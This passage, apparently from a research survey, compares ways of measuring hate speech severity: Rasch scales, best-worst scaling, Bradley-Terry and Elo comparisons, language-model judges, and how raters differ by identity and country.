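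Because the score depends on the total, it can also differ from what most people would mean by severity. If each item's answers are numbered from 0 upward, the highest possible total after merging is 21. A tirade of slurs that gets the most hateful answer on every item except violence and genocide totals 19. For a proposal, in dry official language, to kill everyone in a minority, a rater might call the sentiment neutral (2 points), the tone disrespectful (3) and the stance strongly attacking (3), give 1 point each for insult, humiliation and status, and answer yes (1 point each) on hate speech, violence and genocide. The total would be 14, so from the same rater the proposal would get a lower score than the tirade, whereas Bahador's scale would rank the proposal as more severe.

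A rater who reads a proposal for mass murder will probably call it strongly disrespectful and insulting, however polite its wording. It then gets a high score, but only because the rater's view of how terrible the proposal is has affected their answers about its tone. A rater who takes each question literally would give it a lower score.

### How finely the scale separates comments

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94, meaning that 94% of the variation in scores reflects differences between comments and 6% is error. Two standard formulas convert this reliability into the number of levels the scale can distinguish. Separation, the ratio of real variation to error, is the square root of 0.94/0.06, or about 4. The number of strata, meaning levels whose centres are three standard errors apart, is (4 × separation + 1)/3, or about 5.6. The scale can therefore distinguish five or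 six levels, fewer than the eight in the researchers' scheme.

Most of those levels, however, fall below the range for hate speech. UC Berkeley's rough cut-off for hate speech is a score of 0.5, and the full range of scores runs from about −8 to 5. The scores have a standard deviation of about 2.06 logits, so an error share of 6% means a typical standard error of about half a logit, and the strata are about 1.5 logits apart. That leaves room for about two strata between the cut-off and the genocidal example, a demand to deport or kill an ethnic group, which scores 2.69. Some comments score higher than that.

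Even 0.94 is probably optimistic. Reliability rises when the comments differ more from one another, and Kennedy and colleagues deliberately sampled from the extremes. The same questionnaire should be less reliable on an ordinary day's comments, most of which are neutral. The basic model also treats a rater's ten answers about a comment as independent, although a rater who has misread a joke will probably get several of them wrong together. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that the rater bundle model, which allows for this, would give a more accurate figure. The items also overlap a good deal. According to the slides, a version with only six of them had a reliability of 0.92. By the same formulas, that is just under five strata.

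Many comments also have fewer raters than the design intended. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses 3,000 comments from the corpus, none of them from the reference set. These comments have 7,082 votes on the hate speech item, or about 2.4 each, and 379 of the comments have a tie for the most common answer.

That study uses the yes, no and unclear answers and ignores the continuous score, which is convenient but discards a lot of information. Kennedy and colleagues compared each comment's score with how much its raters agreed on the hate speech item. The correlation was 0.60, so the item accounts for only 36% of the variation in the score.

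### Predicting the score from the text

Kennedy and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict the score from a comment's text. The best one used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 355 million parameters. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores of comments held out of training. For comparison, the researchers tested two existing classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes comment-moderation tools. The correlation was 0.66 for Jigsaw's toxicity score and 0.42 for its identity-attack score, even though identity attack sounds closer to hate speech.

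The comparison was somewhat unfair to Jigsaw, because RoBERTa had trained on more than 28,000 comments from the same corpus. Jigsaw's classifiers also estimate the probability that a comment is toxic or an identity attack, not how severe it is. A classifier could assign a probability of 99% to both a slur and a death threat. A neutral comment and a kind one may both get a probability near zero, although their severity scores are far apart. This could partly explain why the identity-attack score did worse than the toxicity score.

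RoBERTa's correlation of 0.84 is less impressive as a measure of how well it separates degrees of hatefulness. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 1.08 logits, while the hostile and genocidal examples are only 1.51 logits apart. Much of the correlation may come from distinguishing supportive comments from hateful ones.

One version of the network first predicted the answers to the ten items, then calculated the score from them with the Rasch model. It did about as well as the version that predicted the score directly, with a correlation of 0.84 for both. A moderator using it could see, for example, that a comment's high score came from a probable yes on violence. These results are from 2020 and show what small models could do when trained specifically for this task. They are weak evidence about current language models, which can answer the same questions without that training.

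### Are the steps equal?

Kennedy and colleagues call the result an interval scale. In the model, if one comment is one logit more severe than another, its odds of a yes are 2.72 times as high, whichever item or rater is involved and wherever the two comments are on the scale. In the worked example, a comment of severity 1 would have odds of 7.4 on insult and 0.14 on genocide. At severity 2, the odds would be 20.1 and 0.37.

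Researchers in the Rasch tradition call this consistency invariance. Statisticians usually look for a model that fits the data, but to achieve invariance, Rasch researchers keep the model and revise or remove the items and raters that don't fit it. Comparisons between comments then shouldn't depend on which questions the researchers asked or which raters answered. Future researchers could add an item or recruit new raters and still put comments on the old scale.

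More flexible models let items differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of a yes rises with severity. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and another has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. A comment of severity 0 gets a yes with probability 0.50 on the first item and 0.27 on the second, so the second is harder. At severity 2 the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95, which makes the second item easier. Kennedy and colleagues reject such models because the items' order of difficulty then depends on the severity of the comment.

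Critics who prefer the flexible models reply that if items really do behave this way, a model that doesn't allow for it is inaccurate. They add that it wastes information, because an answer to a sharply discriminating item is more informative about a comment than an answer to a vague one and should count for more. And if researchers remove whatever doesn't fit the model, the good fit of what remains isn't strong evidence for it.

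The choice of model probably makes little difference to the scores for this corpus. The Rasch model assumes that every item has a discrimination of 1, and Kennedy and colleagues' estimates run from 0.87 for dehumanization to 1.12 for genocide. A model that lets discrimination vary would therefore count a yes on genocide only slightly more than a yes on dehumanization, and the tirade would still outscore the official proposal. The items' fit statistics, which should be near 1, were all between 0.85 and 1.19.

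The complaint about removing data is harder to dismiss. The researchers got the good fit after merging answers and excluding almost a third of the raters. Many of the excluded raters were plainly not doing the task, but the rule against unpredictable raters could also remove a careful person with unusual views, such as someone who shrugs off insults but objects strongly to any claim that one group is superior. The scale therefore measures severity as seen by people whose answers follow fairly conventional patterns.

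Good fit also can't prove that equal steps in logits are equal steps in hatefulness. Taking the exponential of every severity, difficulty, strictness and threshold, and replacing the subtractions with divisions, gives a model that predicts exactly the same answers, but equal differences on the old scale become equal ratios on the new one. The ratings therefore can't show which scale has the right spacing. Researchers use logits because they are convenient, and a one-logit step has a clear meaning in terms of the odds of an answer. But the model doesn't establish whether the step from a neutral comment to a biased one adds as much hatefulness as a step of the same number of logits higher up the scale.

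Good fit also doesn't establish what the scores measure. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applies a Rasch model to yes-or-no hate labels, treating the texts as test questions. A text's difficulty reflects how reluctant people are to label it as hateful, which the study suggests interpreting as how controversial the text is. Kennedy and colleagues have better grounds for calling their score severity, because they asked about specific features of each comment and began with a theory of how those features should be ordered.

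### Is severity one dimension?

A single score makes sense only if the ten items mostly measure the same thing, and the corpus offers some evidence that they do. Kennedy and colleagues found positive correlations between all the items, ranging from 0.31 to 0.93, the latter between violence and genocide. Sachdeva and colleagues found that items close together in difficulty tend to correlate more strongly than items far apart, as expected if they lie along a line.

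But Sachdeva and colleagues also found that ratings for violence and genocide, though strongly correlated with each other, were only weakly correlated with the other ratings. One reading is that there are two dimensions, contempt and calls to harm people. If so, the tirade is high on the first and the official proposal is high on the second, and giving each a single score means trading one dimension off against the other.

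Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, found something similar with a different method. They drew up 39 statements about a post, such as "This post encourages violence", and had 170 people use them to rate two posts, one hateful and one neutral. Factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, gave five factors. One was violence, and the others were roughly fear of a group, harmful or slanderous claims, groundless accusation and moral violation.

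That is weak evidence against a single scale of texts. With only two posts, much of the variation came from differences between raters, and a hundred more posts might have produced a different pattern. Three of the correlations between factors were also above 0.75, high enough that the factors may not be distinct. Sang and Stanton say it is too early to decide whether to combine them. Kennedy and colleagues avoided factor analysis, partly because it treats ordinal answers as if they were already measurements on an interval scale.

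*Factoring Hate Speech* (2023) seems to make a stronger case. It divides hate speech into five categories, including prejudice, contempt and calls for violence, and finds no considerable correlation between any two of them in 1,050 tweets. It describes the correlation between prejudice and contempt, 0.12, as minor.

Low correlations are much less informative when some categories are rare, however. If 20% of tweets are abusive, 1% call for violence, and every tweet that calls for violence is also abusive, the two labels form a perfect scale, with violence one step above abuse, yet the correlation between them is only 0.20. Rarity could therefore explain some of the weak correlations that Sachdeva and colleagues found for violence and genocide. Kennedy and colleagues used a type of correlation that is less sensitive to rarity, and even their lowest figure was 0.31.

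A single dimension therefore seems a reasonable approximation for most comments. It is least reliable for comments that express much more contempt than violence, or the reverse, such as a vicious insult without a threat or a calm argument for killing people. Good item fit statistics are only weak evidence against a second dimension, because they can also occur when a second dimension exists but is closely related to the first.

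### Counterspeech and genocide on one line

Putting hate speech on the same scale as its opposite is odder, because the absence of hatred is not the same as support. Kennedy and colleagues combined them so that they could study counterspeech as well as hate. Four of their items have a positive end, because a comment can express positive sentiment, show respect, defend a group or flatter its status. The items on insult, humiliation, dehumanization, violence and genocide stop at the absence of the feature, so a kind comment and a neutral one should both get a "strongly disagree" on whether they call for violence.

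After the merging, only the sentiment, respect and attack-or-defend items have enough answer options to separate neutral from supportive speech well. The lower half of the scale therefore measures something like warmth, while the upper part increasingly depends on whether a comment calls for harm. The shift is gradual, but a one-logit difference in warmth has little in common with a one-logit difference in violence beyond its effect on the odds.

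Counterspeech fits the scale worst. People who argue against hatred often sound angry, and they may repeat the claim they are rejecting. The counterspeech example scores −0.82. It says that Muslims are very unlikely to shoot Americans and compares this with gun deaths in a "christian" country. UC Berkeley's rough cut-off for counterspeech and supportive speech is −1, so the example would count as neutral or ambiguous. Its score is far closer to that of advice about getting a job (−0.50) than to that of the friendly message from the bisexual commenter (−2.99).

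The status item can lower the score of a supremacist comment. Raters identified the group a comment was about, then said whether the comment described that group as inferior or superior, and "strongly superior" counts as the least hateful answer. If a commenter writes that white people are the master race and a rater marks only white people as the group concerned, the literal answer is "strongly superior".

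Researchers grading only hate speech can ignore the supportive half of the scale, but that half greatly widens the spread of scores. The wider spread raises both the scale's reliability (0.94) and any model's correlation with the full range of scores.

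## Scales built by comparing texts

Kennedy and colleagues inferred the order of comments from ten answers about each one. A more direct method is to show people several texts, ask which is most severe, and compute a scale from their choices.

Comparing texts also avoids some of the inconsistency of numerical ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people rate how positive or negative English words and phrases were, from −4 to 4. When the same person rated a term again, minutes or days later, the two ratings differed in 37% of cases. Someone whose standards have drifted can usually still tell which of two texts is worse. Jigsaw gave a similar reason for a competition in which entrants scored about 14,000 Wikipedia discussion comments and were marked against people's rankings of pairs. According to SJSU's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw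 Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, each person may judge severity by a different standard.

### Best-worst scaling

Raters can't compare every pair in a large collection, so best-worst scaling gets more information from each answer by showing them four texts at a time. *Ruddit* (Hada, Sudhir and colleagues, 2021) used this method to score the offensiveness of 6,000 English Reddit comments. Suppose a rater sees comments A, B, C and D, and picks A as the most offensive and D as the least. A is then more offensive than B, C and D, and both B and C are more offensive than D. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C.

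Hada and colleagues generated 12,000 random sets of four comments, with each comment appearing in eight sets. Six people judged each set, so each comment received 48 judgments. A comment's score is the share of judgments in which raters picked it as the most offensive, minus the share in which they picked it as the least offensive. For example, if raters pick a comment as the most offensive 30 times, the least offensive 6 times, and neither 12 times, its score is 30/48 − 6/48 = 0.5.

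Scores run from −1 to 1. A score of 0 can mean that a comment is bland and raters never pick it, or that it is divisive and they pick it 24 times as the most offensive and 24 times as the least.

The usual measures of agreement don't suit this method. When two comments are about equally offensive, raters should disagree about which is worse, and that disagreement gives the comments similar scores. Hada and colleagues instead measured split-half reliability. They randomly divided the judgments of each set into two halves, computed scores from each half, and correlated the two lists of scores. Over 100 random splits, the average Pearson correlation was 0.88 and the average Spearman correlation was 0.86. Each half contains only 24 judgments per comment, so scores from all the judgments should be more reliable. The standard correction for this gives about 0.94, the same figure Kennedy and colleagues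 report for their scale.

However, both halves use the same sets of four comments. A comment grouped by chance with unusually mild ones will score too high in both halves, and the correlation won't reveal the error.

The best evidence that best-worst scaling is more reliable than rating comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who scored the same 3,207 words and phrases both ways. With equal numbers of judgments, split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling needed about 30% as many judgments to reach 0.95. The gap was widest for complicated phrases, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where reliability was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. This is encouraging for using best-worst scaling on hate speech, since comments are more complicated than single words.

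But the numbers of judgments are not really comparable, because each best-worst judgment requires reading four texts and making two choices. In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) tried a yes-or-no label, a five-point rating and best-worst scaling on 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. Best-worst scaling took the most time and cost the most money.

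### What is at each end of Ruddit

The lowest-scoring Ruddit comments are supportive, such as one reassuring someone that a woman is going to be fine. Most comments in the middle are neutral. Comments near the top include one telling Trump supporters to kill themselves (0.60) and a string of obscenities in an argument about voting for Biden (0.96).

Neither is a clear case of hate speech, because Ruddit measures offensiveness, a broader category. Its instructions to raters covered name-calling, bullying, angry outbursts and hurtful sarcasm, whether or not they targeted a group. The words most strongly associated with the top fifth of the score range are nearly all swear words, while "muslim" and "gay" are associated with the fifth below it. One comment containing the sentence "We should murder the families of terrorists" scores only 0.5. The comment looks sarcastic, which may explain its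 score, but Ruddit is still not a scale that runs from insults up to calls for killing.

Reddit's moderators had also removed rule-breaking comments before Hada and colleagues collected the data, so the top of the scale is the worst of the comments that remained.

Only 25 comments are in the top tenth of the score range, above 0.8. The 12,000 sets contain 72,000 pairs, about one in 250 of all possible pairs, so raters probably compared the comments directly in only one or two of the 300 pairs among those 25. The order of the worst comments therefore depends almost entirely on how consistently raters judged each one worse than ordinary comments. In a collection like this, raters would judge both a threat and a call for genocide worse nearly every time, so both would score close to 1. To separate them, researchers would need a second round of comparisons among only the top comments.

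Swear words also make the scores easier to predict. Hada and colleagues trained HateBERT, a small language model adapted to abusive Reddit comments, to predict the scores. Its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with people's scores on the full dataset, and 0.81 when the researchers left out every comment with a swear word. The drop may be partly because the remaining comments cover a narrower range of scores.

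### From choices to distances

Subtracting shares treats a win over a vicious comment the same as a win over a birthday greeting. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, takes the opponent into account. It gives each text a score and assumes that the probability of a rater picking A over B as the more severe depends only on the difference between their scores:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

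The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.73 if A is ahead by 1, and 0.88 if A is ahead by 2. A computer finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

This is close to the Rasch model, with a second text in place of the survey item. The log-odds that a rater picks text A as worse than text B are A's score minus B's. A strict rater is strict about both texts, so strictness cancels in the subtraction. No other difference between raters cancels, so two raters will still disagree about which text is worse if one thinks slurs are worse than calm arguments for deportation and the other thinks the opposite.

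A large distance between two texts means that people nearly always agree on which is worse, not necessarily that one is much worse. For example, almost everyone would say that a threat to break two of someone's fingers is worse than a threat to break one. Based on that pair alone, the model would put the two threats far apart, although they are nearly as bad as each other. If a text is judged worse in every comparison, the score that best fits those judgments is infinite, so researchers have to add a penalty that keeps scores finite. This is most likely to happen with the most severe text in the collection.

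Elo ratings, devised for chess players, use the same curve in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The difference is that Elo updates the ratings after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the probability of winning, and *K* sets how fast ratings change. With *K* at 32, a text rated 1,200 that is compared with one rated 1,000 has an expected result of 0.76. It gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses. Elo makes it easy to add new texts, but the final ratings depend partly on the order of the comparisons. There is less reason to give recent comparisons more weight for texts than for chess players, because a player's skill changes and a text's wording doesn't.

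### Language models as the judges

A language model can compare texts far more cheaply than people can. In *Advancing Harmful Content Detection in Organizational Research*, Akben and Satko (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, pick the more harmful of two texts, and turned its choices into Elo ratings. The model answered only "A" or "B", which they argue makes it less likely to refuse or be overcautious.

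On a public hate speech dataset, labels derived from the Elo ratings were right 86% of the time, compared with 78% when the model classified each text directly. The figures were 81% and 73% on office emails, half of which contained a microaggression (a subtle slight) that the researchers had inserted. Direct classification found only half of the microaggressions but was almost never wrong when it flagged one. The Elo method found 82% of them but raised many more false alarms.

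This suggests that much of the gain came from a less cautious cut-off rather than better judgment of which texts are worse. The test also used yes-or-no labels, so it doesn't show whether the model ranked the hateful texts correctly. Because Akben and Satko didn't have the model rate texts on a graded scale, the study can't show that comparing texts works better than rating them.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison on political texts in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. The three tasks were to grade how much fear of immigration people expressed in survey answers, how negative campaign advertisements were about opponents, and how far members of Congress were grandstanding in hearings rather than seeking information. People had already compared pairs of these texts, and Licht and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to those choices to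 get reference scores. Five 2024 language models from the Llama and Qwen families then either rated each text from 1 to 9 or judged the same pairs.

The ratings clustered on a few values. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. When hundreds of texts share a rating, the ratings cannot rank them against each other.

Researchers can recover some of the detail lost in whole-number ratings without comparing texts. Before a model outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and researchers can average the ratings using these probabilities as weights. If a model gives 6 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 10%, the weighted rating is 6.5. Another text whose most likely rating is also 6 might get 5.8.

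Licht and colleagues found that comparisons gave better measurements than plain ratings, but weighted ratings did better still. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 72B, which saw five examples before each judgment. Order is the Spearman correlation with the reference scores. Error is the typical distance from them (the root mean square), on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Order, comparisons | Order, weighted ratings | Error, comparisons | Error, weighted ratings |
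|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Weighted ratings matched the reference order more closely than comparisons did on all three tasks, even though the reference scores came from the same pairs and the same statistical model as the comparisons. That overlap should have favoured the comparisons. Comparisons matched the distances between scores more closely on two of the three tasks, perhaps partly because of the shared method.

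A single method can also order texts well but space them poorly. Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B ordered the advertisements about equally well by weighted rating (0.89 and 0.91), but Llama's error was more than twice as large (0.29 versus 0.13). Llama assigned so much probability to its most likely ratings that weighting barely spread them out.

Weighted ratings also take far fewer prompts than comparisons. Rating the 3,499 congressional statements takes 3,499 prompts. Comparing the dataset's 38,348 pairs takes more than 150,000, because Licht and colleagues put each pair to the model in four versions, swapping the order and the labels, since models tend to favour a position. However, users of many commercial models can see few or none of the model's probabilities, which leaves them with plain ratings or comparisons.

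Human comparisons aren't a perfect standard either. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of survey answers on which Qwen's ratings and the human reference scores strongly disagreed, and had four people judge them without knowing which method had produced which order. The majority agreed with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the reference scores on one, and the rest were ties or had no valid majority. Two of the four judges had helped write the study, and choosing the most extreme disagreements tends to select errors in the human scores. Still, a Bradley-Terry scale built from a few dozen human choices per text can evidently misplace some texts badly.

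### Ties and forced choices

How much comparing helps depends on how ties are counted. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether models could identify which of two chatbot replies made more appropriate use of the information it had about the user. When the models rated each reply from 1 to 5, the better reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, so the ratings were wrong in about 1%. When the models compared the replies directly, they picked the better one 89.0% of the time and the wrong one 11% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would have made the ratings right about 81% of the time, so comparing did add some information about the tied pairs.

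Forcing a model to choose between two texts can hide that it rates them about equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers that they had rated almost equally. The models still picked winners, but they often changed their pick when asked again. Repeated comparisons would show that such a pair is close to even, which a single comparison would record as a clear win. Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model allow ties, which is safer if many of the texts are about equally severe.

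A model that rates texts poorly doesn't reliably do better by comparing them. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open-weight (downloadable) models in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*. Many of the models gave every reply to hate speech the same rating, so their ratings couldn't rank the replies. Yet when the models compared replies directly, their agreement with experts was not significantly better overall. Where models did vary their ratings, the order implied by the ratings sometimes matched the experts better than the direct comparisons did. The experts had rated the replies rather than compared them, which may have favoured ratings. The study tested judgements of counterspeech quality, so it is only indirect evidence about how models grade hate speech.

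### Where hate speech begins

Even good comparisons can't show where on the scale speech becomes hateful or punishable. In best-worst scaling, each judgment picks one text as the most severe and one as the least severe, so the average score is always 0 if all texts appear equally often. A collection of birthday greetings would have the same average as a collection of calls for genocide. The Bradley-Terry model has the same limitation, because adding 10 to every score doesn't change the differences between scores, which determine the predicted choices. Researchers usually anchor the scores by setting the average to 0 or choosing one text as the reference.

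Poletto and colleagues converted best-worst scores for their Italian tweets into yes-or-no labels. With a cut-off of 0, about 41% of the tweets counted as hate speech. With a cut-off of 0.5, about 17% did, close to the 16% that raters had called hateful when asked directly. The cut-off of 0.5 looked sensible only because it roughly matched those direct answers, since nothing in the comparisons favoured it over 0. It also wouldn't carry over to another collection, because a tweet's score depends on the other tweets in its collection.

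A service could set a cut-off by including reference comments that its moderators have already ruled on and seeing where other comments rank relative to them. People or models could do all the comparisons, but the moderators would still have to decide which reference comments to remove. A court would also have to weigh the Rabat factors outside the text.

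## How far people differ in the severity they see

Researchers usually merge many people's judgments into one order of severity, whether they build the scale from levels, ratings or comparisons. If those people disagree, the merged order may match nobody's view, and a language model that reproduces it has matched an average rather than a shared judgment.

### Stricter raters and raters with another order

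In an invented example, three people rate the severity of three comments about the same group from 1 to 5.

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calm argument for deporting the group | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| A comparison to vermin | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| A vicious slur with no threat | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Ben rates every comment one point more severe than Ana does, so they agree on the order. A Rasch model can estimate that difference in strictness and remove it. Carla ranks the comments in the opposite order to Ana, but both sets of ratings add up to 12, so the model estimates the same strictness for both raters and makes no correction. If Ana and Carla are the only raters, all three comments average 4, as they would if both raters thought the comments equally bad.

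In a Rasch analysis, a rater who ranks comments in a different order from most other raters fits the model poorly. Kennedy and colleagues excluded such raters, so their scale may understate how much people disagree about order. Krippendorff's alpha doesn't separate disagreement about order from differences in strictness, so either could explain the low alphas in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

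A rater can also be stricter about comments on one group than about comments on another. This changes how the rater orders comments about different groups, but not comments about the same group.

### Comments about the rater's own group

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*. They began with two comments that each had more than 50 raters. The first told a Black woman to shut up and insulted her race and sex. Black annotators rated it as more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white annotators did, but the two groups agreed about how violent it was. The second claimed that women don't need to be funny because they can get sex without being funny. Women rated it as more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups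 gave similar answers on whether it was hate speech.

Across the whole corpus, the Rasch model was fitted separately to 19,686 ratings of comments about Black people and 7,333 ratings of comments about white people. Item difficulties were held fixed to keep the results on the same scale. Each of the 4,276 Black or white annotators who had rated both kinds of comment therefore had two strictness values. The median Black annotator was 0.35 logits less strict about comments targeting Black people than about those targeting white people, which multiplies the odds of a more hateful answer by e^0.35, or 1.42. The median white annotator was 0.03 logits less strict about comments targeting white people.

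A shift of 0.35 logits is about the distance between the corpus's examples of hostility and dehumanization, and about a third of the distance from dehumanization to violence. So it can reverse the order of two comments about different groups if they are close in severity, but it would rarely put an insult above a threat.

Individual annotators varied far more than these medians suggest, but much of that variation is probably noise, because the 4,276 annotators rated at most 1.7 comments about white people each, on average. When Sachdeva and colleagues tested annotators one by one, most showed no statistically significant lean, though there was too little data per person to rule out real leans.

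Ratings also varied with traits other than race. Liberals leaned more than conservatives toward seeing hate in comments about Black people rather than in comments about white people, as did non-religious annotators compared with Christians, women compared with men, and queer annotators compared with straight ones. Income and education made no significant difference. In a further model covering eight racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators all rated comments about their own group as significantly more hateful. Latinx annotators did not, although they provided plenty of ratings.

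Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, studied which meanings go with high scores in the same corpus. They took 44,813 ratings of comments about people of color and represented each comment by averaging numerical representations of its words' meanings. The meanings that predicted high scores were much the same for white annotators and annotators of color. Slurs, comparisons to vermin and talk of killing went with high scores, while talk of cities, music and achievement went with low ones.

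Differences between white annotators and annotators of color accounted for 1.9% of the variation that the shared pattern left unexplained, or less than 1% of all the variation. Words about attacks and disease predicted high scores more strongly for white annotators, while Spanish-language conflict within a community and emotional commentary on race predicted them more strongly for annotators of color. When Ostrowicki and Plisiecki repeated the analysis with another set of word meanings, the overall difference remained, but the words behind it changed.

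This study may also not have measured annotators' judgments at all. Its outcome may have been the corpus's continuous score for each comment, which is the same whoever rated it. The model explained 66% of the variation in the outcome, which would be remarkable for individual ratings that agree as poorly as these do, but is plausible for a score that combines several raters. If the outcome was the comment's score, the differences between groups would reflect which comments each group happened to receive. The separate strictness estimates are better evidence, and they also suggest modest differences.

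### Beliefs about the group and the claim

Raters' opinions of a group may matter, as well as whether they belong to it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, 857 US adults rated a typical member of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, on friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. They then judged whether each of 56 posts, seven per group, was hate speech. A separate Rasch model for each group estimated how readily each person labelled posts about that group as hate speech.

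People applied the hate label more readily when they thought the target group was intelligent. Each extra point on the eight-point intelligence scale went with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. The other three traits, which the researchers combined into a measure of warmth, made no significant difference. So one person's strictness can change with the target group, and a single correction for that person would miss the change. The researchers deliberately chose posts that expert annotators disagreed on, so the effect may be smaller for clear-cut posts.

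How hateful people find a claim also depends on whether they accept it. *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* collected judgments from women and men on 400 statements about women. The two sexes rated extreme cases consistently. Statements counted as hateful only if people tended to disagree with them. If the same holds for individuals, two people with opposing politics will rank some statements differently, because each will see less hate in the claims they believe.

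Sang and Stanton found five dimensions in people's judgments of two posts, one hateful and one neutral, and tested whether age and personality affect those judgments. They conclude that both do, and that older people hold different beliefs about content that advocates violence, which is a stronger claim than their age results support. The statements related to the five dimensions in the same way for both age groups, and the groups' baseline answers were statistically indistinguishable. Only the amount of unexplained variation differed, and just 27 of the 170 participants were outside the 18–33 age group. The results for personality were similar, except for a few signs that baseline answers differed, for example on violence between more and less conscientious people. Because the study used only one hateful post, it couldn't show whether people rank hateful texts differently.

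### Comparing countries

The most detailed international ranking covers kinds of harmful content rather than individual hateful texts. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of content, from clickbait to child exploitation. Each person saw 33 of these, chosen at random and described through examples such as a post that calls people from a certain country insects. For each kind, they said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately.

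The researchers rescaled each person's answers to a common range, which removes most of the difference between people who set high fines and people who set low ones. The remaining differences are mainly in how people rank the kinds of content. Correlations between countries' rankings ran from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). The US ranking correlated at 0.88 with Brazil's and 0.65 with Vietnam's. Only about 100 people per country rated each kind of content, so some of the disagreement is due to chance.

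Jiang and colleagues sort the eight countries into five clusters, but the clusters are barely distinct. The Philippines, which they group with India, also correlates above 0.8 with the United States, Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia.

Countries agreed most about the content at the two ends of the ranking. All eight put clickbait last or second to last, while the sale of marijuana, nearer the middle, divided them most. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because content can average close to 1st or 66th place only if nearly every country ranks it there, while a middling average can come from a mix of high and low ranks. But eight countries are unlikely to have all put clickbait in the bottom two by chance, so their agreement about it is real.

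People agree less at the severe end than the overall pattern suggests. The survey found a consensus on child exploitation and the killing of humans, but the ranks for the sexualization of minors differed by as much as 45 places. Vietnam and Indonesia ranked dehumanizing hate speech higher than other countries did, while Brazil and the United States gave higher ranks to hate speech that calls for excluding a group. This is weak evidence that countries would order the levels of a hate speech scale differently.

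Other surveys also find the most agreement about very serious harms. *Online harassment in majority contexts* (2023), a study of nearly 4,000 people, found that participants in every country considered the sharing of sexual photos without consent the most harmful kind of harassment. People outside the United States saw insults as more harmful than Americans did, especially insults that damage a family's reputation. A ten-country survey of more than 13,500 people, described in heise online's *Social media*, asked what people find acceptable on social media, which is not quite the same as severity. A majority opposed the spread of threats of violence, but answers to some other questions differed greatly by country.

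Studies of hate speech labels also find national differences, but they can't show whether people in different countries would rank items by severity in a different order. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), annotators from five countries labelled the same set of items that combine images and text. Chinese annotators called about 63% of them hate speech, and US annotators 51%. If the Americans only had a higher threshold for hate speech, the Chinese annotators would have flagged everything the Americans did, plus another 12% of the items. But the two groups could also have flagged quite different items. Annotators within each country also disagreed a good deal, with alphas between 0.39 and 0.47.

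*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared agreement between countries with agreement between randomly chosen groups of annotators. Annotators from closely related countries agreed more than the random groups did, and those from culturally distant countries agreed less. Nationality therefore matters beyond the usual variation between individuals, although yes-or-no labels don't show whether annotators ranked the posts differently or only drew the line for hate speech at different points.

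### One scale or several

Researchers can correct for disagreement and keep one scale, or keep several and report whose each one is.

The best argument for a single scale is that a comment's score shouldn't depend on who rated it. In the paper introducing the corpus, Sachdeva and colleagues argue that raters don't need to agree if each rater's strictness is estimated. They add that a neural network can take strictness as an input and predict how stricter or less strict people would rate a comment. One scale could then serve several communities, as long as they differ only in strictness. A single scale also makes it much easier for a moderation team to decide which comments to review first. The identity effects in the corpus are small compared with the difference in severity between an insult and a threat.

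When people rank severity differently, the scale mostly follows the largest group of raters. More than 80% of the corpus's annotators were white, nearly half had some graduate education, and all were in the United States. A language model that ranks severity as these annotators do may not rank it as other people would.

Even a small, consistent difference in how raters score comments can matter when researchers combine many scores. A consistent shift of 0.35 logits is smaller than the typical error in one comment's score, but it doesn't cancel out over thousands of comments as random errors tend to. If most raters see comments about a minority as slightly milder than its members do, a platform that compares the hate aimed at different groups will underestimate what that minority receives, at least by its members' standards.

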